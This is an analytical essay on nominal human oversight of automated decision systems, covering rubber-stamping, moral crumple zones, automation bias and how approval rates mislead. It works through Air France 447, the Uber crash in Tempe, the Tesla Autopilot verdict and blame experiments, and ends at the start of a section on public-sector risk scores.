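# Nominal human oversight of AI: rubber-stamping and moral crumple zones

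## What makes human oversight real or nominal

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises what an AI system recommends or does and can, at least on paper, step in. For example, a program in a benefits office might read each claim and recommend "pay" or "refuse", with nothing taking effect until a clerk clicks a button. She gets through 400 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and she accepts nearly every recommendation. She may be reading carefully and finding that the program is almost always right, or she may have stopped reading some time in her first week. The office's records look the same in both cases, with her name on all 400 decisions.

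A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can change, its output before it takes effect. Lawmakers favor this arrangement. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight is nominal when the person formally decides but lacks the understanding, authority, time or incentive to decide differently from the system. The usual symptom is rubber-stamping, or approving output without checking whether it is right. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight".

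Nominal oversight may be widespread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Being in the loop also does not by itself make someone an overseer. As *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out, a person who has to click "approve" on every decision is a step in the process, and someone who watches from outside and can intervene when needed may oversee the system better.

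### What the reviewer is for

Whether oversight works depends on what the reviewer is there to do, which the rules seldom specify. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a human might fill, including slowing a system down and keeping somebody in a job.

The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is poor for a safeguard, and the gap between the two rates does not cleanly measure what the reviewers added, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

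A reviewer can also give the affected person someone to appeal to. Some people hold that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human matters because of what she does, such as hearing an objection or considering circumstances that the program ignored. A sympathetic face is not enough on this version, and they give the example of a clerk at the Department of Motor Vehicles who can only tell people that the computer won't let her do anything else.

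Another purpose of human oversight is to have someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the human has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without those, the human is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge". Elish's better-known term, "moral crumple zone", describes a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over.

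These purposes require different powers. To correct errors, the reviewer must be able to change the result. To explain a decision, she must understand how the machine reached it, but she need not be able to alter it. To absorb blame, she only needs to be present. Nominal oversight probably lasts partly because it absorbs blame quite well, takes almost no money or effort, and looks to outsiders like oversight that can correct errors and explain decisions. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to signal that somebody has done something about the risk.

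### Four things a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and give four conditions a person must meet to do it. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what happens. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and about which action would help. She needs the self-control to decide on an action and carry it through, which a person numb with boredom or lack of sleep cannot do. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the job.

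For someone reviewing files at a desk, real oversight requires understanding, authority, time and incentive. Any of these can be missing without it being apparent from the completed form.

The clerk lacks understanding if her screen shows a score and a button but none of the claimant's letters. She may also lack it with the whole file open. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score. According to a Stanford analysis cited in Spatola's (2026) *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the system's explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has some reason to scrutinise the output.

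A reviewer lacks authority if she has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that her workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. The distinction is sound, but an option can be so unattractive that nobody ever takes it.

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, power, rather than as a separate condition. Time deserves separate mention because the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, can cut it without changing anyone's formal rights. If a proper reading of a claim takes ten minutes, the clerk can read 48 in a day, and the other 352 approvals are only signatures. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports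 a repeated warning in the research literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to get through. The same happens when the output is fluent enough, presumably because nothing in fluent text prompts the reviewer to stop and check.

Reviewers may have an incentive to approve because rejecting can take more work. A clerk who rejects a case, for example, may have to write a report. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who expects to have no good explanation for an override may let the output stand. Productivity targets also encourage approval, as does having a second role. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and check the ranking for unfairness has a reason to check less strictly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would at least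 make the paperwork equal.

Sterz and colleagues also conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, because causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. It follows that the less power or knowledge a reviewer has to catch errors, the less fair it is to blame them for those errors, which is a problem for an organisation that wants a reviewer chiefly as somebody to blame. Reviewers in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link to the drone crash that followed.

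### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even if a deployer grants all four conditions, the overseer may still be unable to do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, that automating most of a task leaves people the hardest part and takes away the practice they need for it.

She begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

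Vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge traces to Mackworth in 1950, showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy out a reading without taking it in.

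Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person can, weighing more variables by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If a plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide which of its decisions to accept.

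Without practice, operators lose the skill of taking over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. After years of only watching, an expert may be a novice again. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. This loss of skill is now called deskilling, and researchers have looked for it in doctors.

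The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Operators who ran a process manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

Reliability makes it harder for an operator to take over. She takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. The less often the system fails, the less practice she gets and the less reason she sees to keep watching. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Slides hosted by NASA make the broader point that more automation brings greater benefits when it works correctly and greater problems when it fails. They also argue that a transparent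 system can soften those problems by keeping people aware of the situation.

Not all of this applies to desk work. The clerk sees a new claim every 72 seconds, so the half-hour limit does not strictly apply to her. A claim can also wait while she thinks, unlike an aircraft, and Bainbridge observed that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But an office that sets a pace of 72 seconds per claim takes away that time to think, which is the main advantage a desk has over a cockpit. A clerk who no longer assesses claims from scratch also loses practice in assessing them, and the errors she is supposed to find are rare.

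### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists distinguish two ways people fail when they work with a machine that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for information and thinking about it, even when other available evidence contradicts the recommendation. Complacency is the failure to monitor the machine because it has given no cause for concern. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

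Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias from complacency by the kind of mistake the machine makes. They studied the first failure after a run of correct performance. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. A clerk shows automation bias if she follows a program's recommendation to refuse a claim because of an undeclared job, although a letter in the file shows that the job ended last year. She shows complacency if the program fails to flag a forged payslip and she never opens the attachment. The two overlap when she refuses the first claim without opening the letter, and Parasuraman and Manzey set out to explain both with one model.

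It is rational to pay less attention to a system that performs well, as Sterz and colleagues note, so over-reliance is not simply laziness. If nothing bad happens for long enough, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Spatola reports from his own research that getting direct answers from a system was associated with growing reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on the system were then worse at detecting even obvious errors. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite mistake and override correct output.

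### What an approval rate can show

The easiest figures for an office to report are its approval rate and its override rate (the share of recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects), but neither proves much about whether the oversight is real.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Rejecting a recommendation reverses it, which corrects a wrong one but makes a right one wrong. Reviewer A rejects 40 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 50 at random and, since one recommendation in 20 is wrong, rejects on average 2.5 wrong ones and 47.5 right ones.

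| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | – |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 10 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Errors left | 10 + 10 = 20 | 47.5 + 47.5 = 95 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 40/50 = 80% | 2.5/50 = 5% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 10/950 ≈ 1.1% | 47.5/950 = 5% | 0% |

Both reviewers approve 95% of the system's recommendations, but A removes more than half of the errors and B nearly doubles them. The reviewers differ in their catch rate and false rejection rate. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer changes. If a reviewer rejects at random, the two rates are equal on average, however many cases they reject.

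If B made 100 rejections at random, B would look more vigilant but do more damage, leaving about 140 errors. This supports the caution in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. A high approval rate is just as ambiguous because, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe, it may reflect a strong model or a ceremonial review.

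Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than she wrongly rejects right ones. With 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, her catch rate has to be more than 19 times her false rejection rate. A's is 76 times as high. If the program improves until only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and A keeps the same two rates, A corrects 4 of the 5 and wrongly rejects about 10 of the other 995. That leaves 11 or 12 errors, where the program alone would have left 5. A's review now adds more errors than it removes because the program makes so few for A to catch. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they often are not. If the 4 corrections save families from losing their income and the 10 mistakes are small overpayments, A's review is still worthwhile.

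An office cannot calculate either rate from its override log, because the errors a reviewer missed are among the approvals. Someone has to check independently which recommendations were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how many deliberately planted errors reviewers detect, though Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make the operator lose trust in it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the approvals. In the example above, an auditor who rechecks 100 of A's approvals should expect to find about one error, and in 100 of B's about five. A much smaller sample would often fail to distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one.

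## Air France 447 and the Uber crash in Tempe: when operators take the blame

An audit can show that a reviewer is missing errors before one of them does serious harm. Without audits, people tend to ask how good the oversight was only after an accident, when they also want to know whom to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they often blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over what happened.

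A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, and people continue to see the machine as sound and the operator as its only faulty part. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose. She means more than scapegoating, because she thinks the way automated systems divide control pushes blame towards the operator.

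She built the idea on two older accidents, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, and applied it to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. No criminal court had ruled on either crash when she wrote, but courts have since dealt with both, so we can now compare her account with what happened.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

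Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, Normal Law, the computers override any command that would take the aircraft outside its safe flight limits. Among other things, this prevents a stall, which happens when the aircraft is too slow and its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. If the computers lose a sensor reading they need, they switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilot more direct control and removes the protection against stalling.

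Just after 2 a.m. the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the ocean floor two years later.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to Alternate Law. The airspeed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to a false 60. The co-pilot who was flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds and the protections, then asked him several times to descend. The flying pilot made some nose-down inputs, but the aircraft kept climbing from its cruising height of 35,000 feet.

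At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. Elish puts the stall angle at about 10 degrees. The aircraft was dropping at some 10,000 feet a minute.

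The stall was by now far worse than when the warning began. The warning had stopped because the computers rejected the sensor readings as invalid at such an extreme angle. Around half a minute later, the pilot pushed the nose down. The angle decreased and the readings became valid again, so the right action set off the alarm that the wrong one had silenced.

The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through their sticks, and near the end both were making inputs at once. The crash killed everyone on board, and the recording stops at 2:14:28, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

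### Elish's argument from certification

Elish's most original argument is about how regulators decide that an autopilot works. They certify it for a limited range of conditions, outside which the pilot has to take over. As she reads guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, whatever happens next.

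An accident can also come from the handover itself, when a pilot who has spent years mostly monitoring suddenly has to fly by hand, at high altitude, with several alarms going off. No certificate covers that combination of person and machine, so if the autopilot passes its test, the pilot appears to be the only component that could have failed.

Under a US federal regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. American courts have consistently upheld this decades-old rule, which has stayed the same as computers have taken over more of the flying. Elish contrasts it with how the industry promoted automation. In 1986 an aviation expert told a newspaper that the new Airbus A320 would be smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People treated the automation as more capable than the pilot,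 yet expected the pilot to outperform it once it disengaged.

The argument is good, but it fits flight 447 less neatly than Elish suggests. The FAA guidance she cites is for Part 23 aircraft, a category of small aeroplanes that doesn't include airliners like the A330, and the US rule on pilots did not govern a French airline's flight over the Atlantic. Both show only how American regulators think about pilots and autopilots. More importantly, the pitot tubes froze, and Airbus already knew that they could. So even if the autopilot passes its test, there is still a mechanical fault to blame, along with the company that was slow to fix it.

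### Three Mile Island and Therac-25

Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

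Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made errors, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote near the start of its report that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

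She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed a particular series of wrong commands quickly enough, the machine released radiation but displayed an error that meant it had not. The technician would then give the dose again. Despite the technicians' role, patients sued the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake".

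Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. Moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, but the public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of flight 447 knew they had a problem. The Therac-25 also did not do what its designers intended, while the other two systems behaved as designed but had inadequate designs.

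These conditions are plausible, but the one counterexample differs from the other cases in all these ways, so it can't show which difference matters. Elish's evidence about blame is also fairly thin. She quotes individual headlines and news reports, mostly American, and doesn't count how many put the operators first. She says she is studying how people perceive blame, not who is legally liable, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports and legal decisions. People may also not go to court if they believe an accident was their own fault.

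### Could the pilots have recovered?

The plainest reading of the flight recorders is that the pilots of flight 447 stalled an aircraft that could still fly. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning was correct throughout the 54 seconds it sounded continuously. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, and at more than 35,000 feet the crew had enough height to do so.

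The crew was also more experienced than Elish suggests. She describes the two co-pilots as relatively young and much less experienced than the captain. This is fair for the co-pilot at the controls, who had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the aircraft type. The other co-pilot had 6,547 hours, and his 4,479 on the type were more than twice the captain's 1,747. All three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season.

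The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) features the crew's actions prominently in its sequence of events. After the blocked probes, it lists control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and their late recognition that the aircraft had left its flight path. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's phrase "inappropriate control inputs".

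Elish concedes much of this. She writes that the pilots had enough information to react, but that the system had in many ways made them less able to use it. She draws on research that followed Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, and notes that the co-pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses.

Her interpretation is weakest for those 54 seconds. A correct warning was sounding and the pilot did the opposite of what it called for, which is hard to blame on a misleading machine. The crew had just lost their speed readings, which may have given them some reason to distrust other instruments, but his colleague had worked out within seconds which readings and protections were gone. Her interpretation is much stronger from the moment the warning stopped, because a confused person who pushes the nose down, hears a stall warning and pulls back again is responding to the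 feedback he gets.

Elish's theory lacks a way to determine how much blame operators deserve. She claims that they get more than their share, not that they are innocent, and her claim is difficult to test without some idea of what their share should be. The French courts had to decide a similar question, at least for the two companies.

### The French courts change their minds

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. The acquittal covered only the criminal charges, and the companies' civil liability stood (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed against the acquittal and in November 2025 asked the appeal court to convict.

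It did so on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor problem was and had failed to inform airlines' crews properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure or told them enough about it. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty verdict* (2026) reports that the agency's own investigation had found years earlier that Airbus knew of problems with this type of pitot tube from at least 2002.

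The two courts disagreed about causation. The first court held that the pilots' actions came between the companies' mistakes and the deaths. The presiding judge on appeal, Sylvie Madec, said that the first court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots were acting. She did not rule out that they had made errors, but said that they had tried everything and gone as far as their abilities allowed, and that "nothing can be held against them". On this view, a pilot's mistake doesn't break the causal chain if the companies had left him unprepared for the situation he faced.

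That goes further than Elish does. She wants responsibility to follow control, and the pilots had some control. If they made errors during those four minutes, "solely and entirely" is a strange way to describe the companies' part, although a criminal court judging two companies doesn't need to assign a share of the blame to pilots who died in the crash.

Both companies said they would appeal, so the verdict may not stand. They have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. The court fined each company 225,000 euros, the legal maximum, which is less than 1,000 euros for each person who died. The verdict fits Elish's point about timing fairly well, since the headlines about the pilots appeared when the BEA published its findings in 2012 and the court convicted the companies 14 years later. But it also shows that operators who serve as a moral crumple zone in news coverage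 don't necessarily take the blame in court.

### What the Uber car detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane approach to a junction, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

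The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and set out what the software had made of Herzberg in the seconds before the crash. The main steps, taken from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were these:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
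|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Drove on at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Held off emergency braking for one second |
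| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The car's sensors picked up Elaine Herzberg in plenty of time. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it could not detect that she was walking across the road, and it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

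Uber deliberately programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car gave the operator no signal that it had begun. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car only began to slow down, although braking hard would have softened the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

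The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brakes could not tell which system's commands should take priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were Volvo's own simulations and they assumed perfect sensors, so the car might have avoided her less often in reality. Even so, Uber had disabled a working safeguard and was relying on a person to replace it.

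### The operator and the company behind her

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, about when the sensors first detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

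The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Uber operator is therefore a much less sympathetic case than the pilots of flight 447. Her brake and steering wheel worked, the street had lighting, and she received no misleading alarms. She had the power to act and could have had the knowledge by looking through the windscreen, which are two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

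Her attention is harder to judge. According to research on vigilance, people can't watch for long when nothing happens, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. But she had brought a television show to the job, and the cameras showed her apparently using something in the console before the car reached the public road, so she wasn't trying to concentrate and gradually failing.

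Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the footage, so if the operator in the Tempe crash had also watched television on earlier shifts, her supervisors would probably not have known. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, had never received a reprimand, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A second person could have noticed both the operator's phone and the pedestrian. Fortune adds that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

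The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. A reader who stops at the first sentence of that finding learns only about a distracted driver. However, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: federal and state authorities, an association of vehicle administrators, and Uber.

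The operator had begun to take the blame well before that. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the operator. The NTSB first described the software failures two months after the crash. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office, which had reviewed the case against Uber, announced in a short letter that it had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. It did not explain its reasoning in the letter. The NTSB released its final report, with its findings on Uber's safety culture, eight months later.

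Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one convicted. Uber, meanwhile, made changes that had been within its control all along. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changed, put a second person back in its cars, and began to monitor operators in real time.

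Elish points out that other drivers may also take the blame when automated cars crash. Google's test cars kept getting hit from behind, and the company blamed human drivers for all but one of its accidents. She suggests that the cars may have been driving so cautiously that people misjudged what they would do. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before Tempe, and 25 of these were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. This might only reflect how common such collisions are in city traffic. Checking would require comparing the rate with that of human drivers on the same streets.

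### A jury divides the fault

Unlike a criminal court, which has to convict or acquit each defendant, a civil jury can divide the fault. A federal jury in Miami divided it in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case that resembled Tempe in some respects. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

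In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million, including roughly $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which applied only to Tesla. These figures come from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relayed a report by the news site Electrek.

McGee was a customer, not a trained employee, so what Tesla had led him to believe about the car mattered. Benavides's estate and Angulo argue that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Elish had already noticed the mixed message in 2015, when Elon Musk said in the same announcement that Tesla's steering software almost let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that they must keep them on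 it. That instruction leaves drivers responsible for the car, even though they may reasonably remember the first statement instead.

Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to throw out the verdict. It argues that the driver's recklessness caused the collision and no defect did (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A trade association of manufacturers supports the company, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

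The manufacturers are right that no carmaker can stop every driver from doing something stupid. But reaching for a dropped phone is ordinary behavior, and a company that sells a system which does most of the steering should expect its customers to be less attentive. The jury seems to have accepted part of each argument, and it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

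These cases differ in too many ways to show whether people generally blame machines less than humans. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this with hypothetical crashes in a paper they first circulated as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) and published in 2020. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. The first study compared four kinds of car that divided control differently. The second compared the mixed human-machine cars with an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one.

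In some of the stories, the second driver caused the death by intervening unnecessarily. Only that driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. Participants blamed the two about equally if both were human or both were machines, but consistently blamed the machine less if only one was human.

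Tempe is a case of the second kind, since the software did not brake and the operator did not take over. The experiment suggests that people would have blamed the software less than a human driver who had made the same error. This directly supports Elish, and is in one way better evidence than her headlines, because the researchers kept the errors the same and changed only who made them. But participants judged short invented stories, without details such as the operator's 23 glances at a phone or the company's decision to switch off the emergency brakes. The appeal judges in Paris worked through the details of their case in a ruling of more than 400 pages, and they ruled against the companies.

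*Don't blame me*, the drone experiment, measured how responsible operators themselves feel. Its 274 participants handled ten emergencies on an autonomous delivery drone. For each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

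Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a small amount of choice seems to be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. All participants could have rejected every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. The single-option group also made the best decisions over the first nine emergencies, because the one action left to them was the right one. Narrowing the choice from six actions to two brought no significant improvement, so in this experiment the computer's help improved decisions only when it offered a single option.

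Participants with one option did not shift responsibility to the drone's developer, whose rating stayed about the same in every group. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI itself, but its results include a statistically significant one. The study was a simulation in which a crash had no real consequences, and the participants were not professional overseers. They were also rating their own responsibility, whereas Awad's participants were judging strangers.

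If both findings hold up outside the laboratory, they are awkward for any organisation that uses a person mainly to approve a machine's decisions. That person will feel less responsible for the result and is therefore likely to be less careful, yet the public will still blame them more than the machine when both make a mistake.

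## Risk scores in public offices: Spain, Poland and Pittsburgh

The clerk with 400 claims a day is fictional, but governments have run systems much like hers. Spanish police use a score to judge how much danger a woman faces from a partner she has reported. Polish job centres used one from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people by the help they could get. In 2016 the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using one to help decide which calls to investigate. In each system, an official formally makes the decision.

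Spanish officers reportedly kept the score in about 95% of cases, while the hotline's staff overrode their tool's strongest recommendation about a third of the time. These figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough that it is worth asking what the hotline's staff had that the Spanish officers lacked.

### How VioGén rates danger

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. Its score predicts whether the man a woman has reported will attack her again, and since 2019 a second scale has estimated the risk that he will kill her. By January 2025 police had used VioGén for more than 7.1 million risk assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

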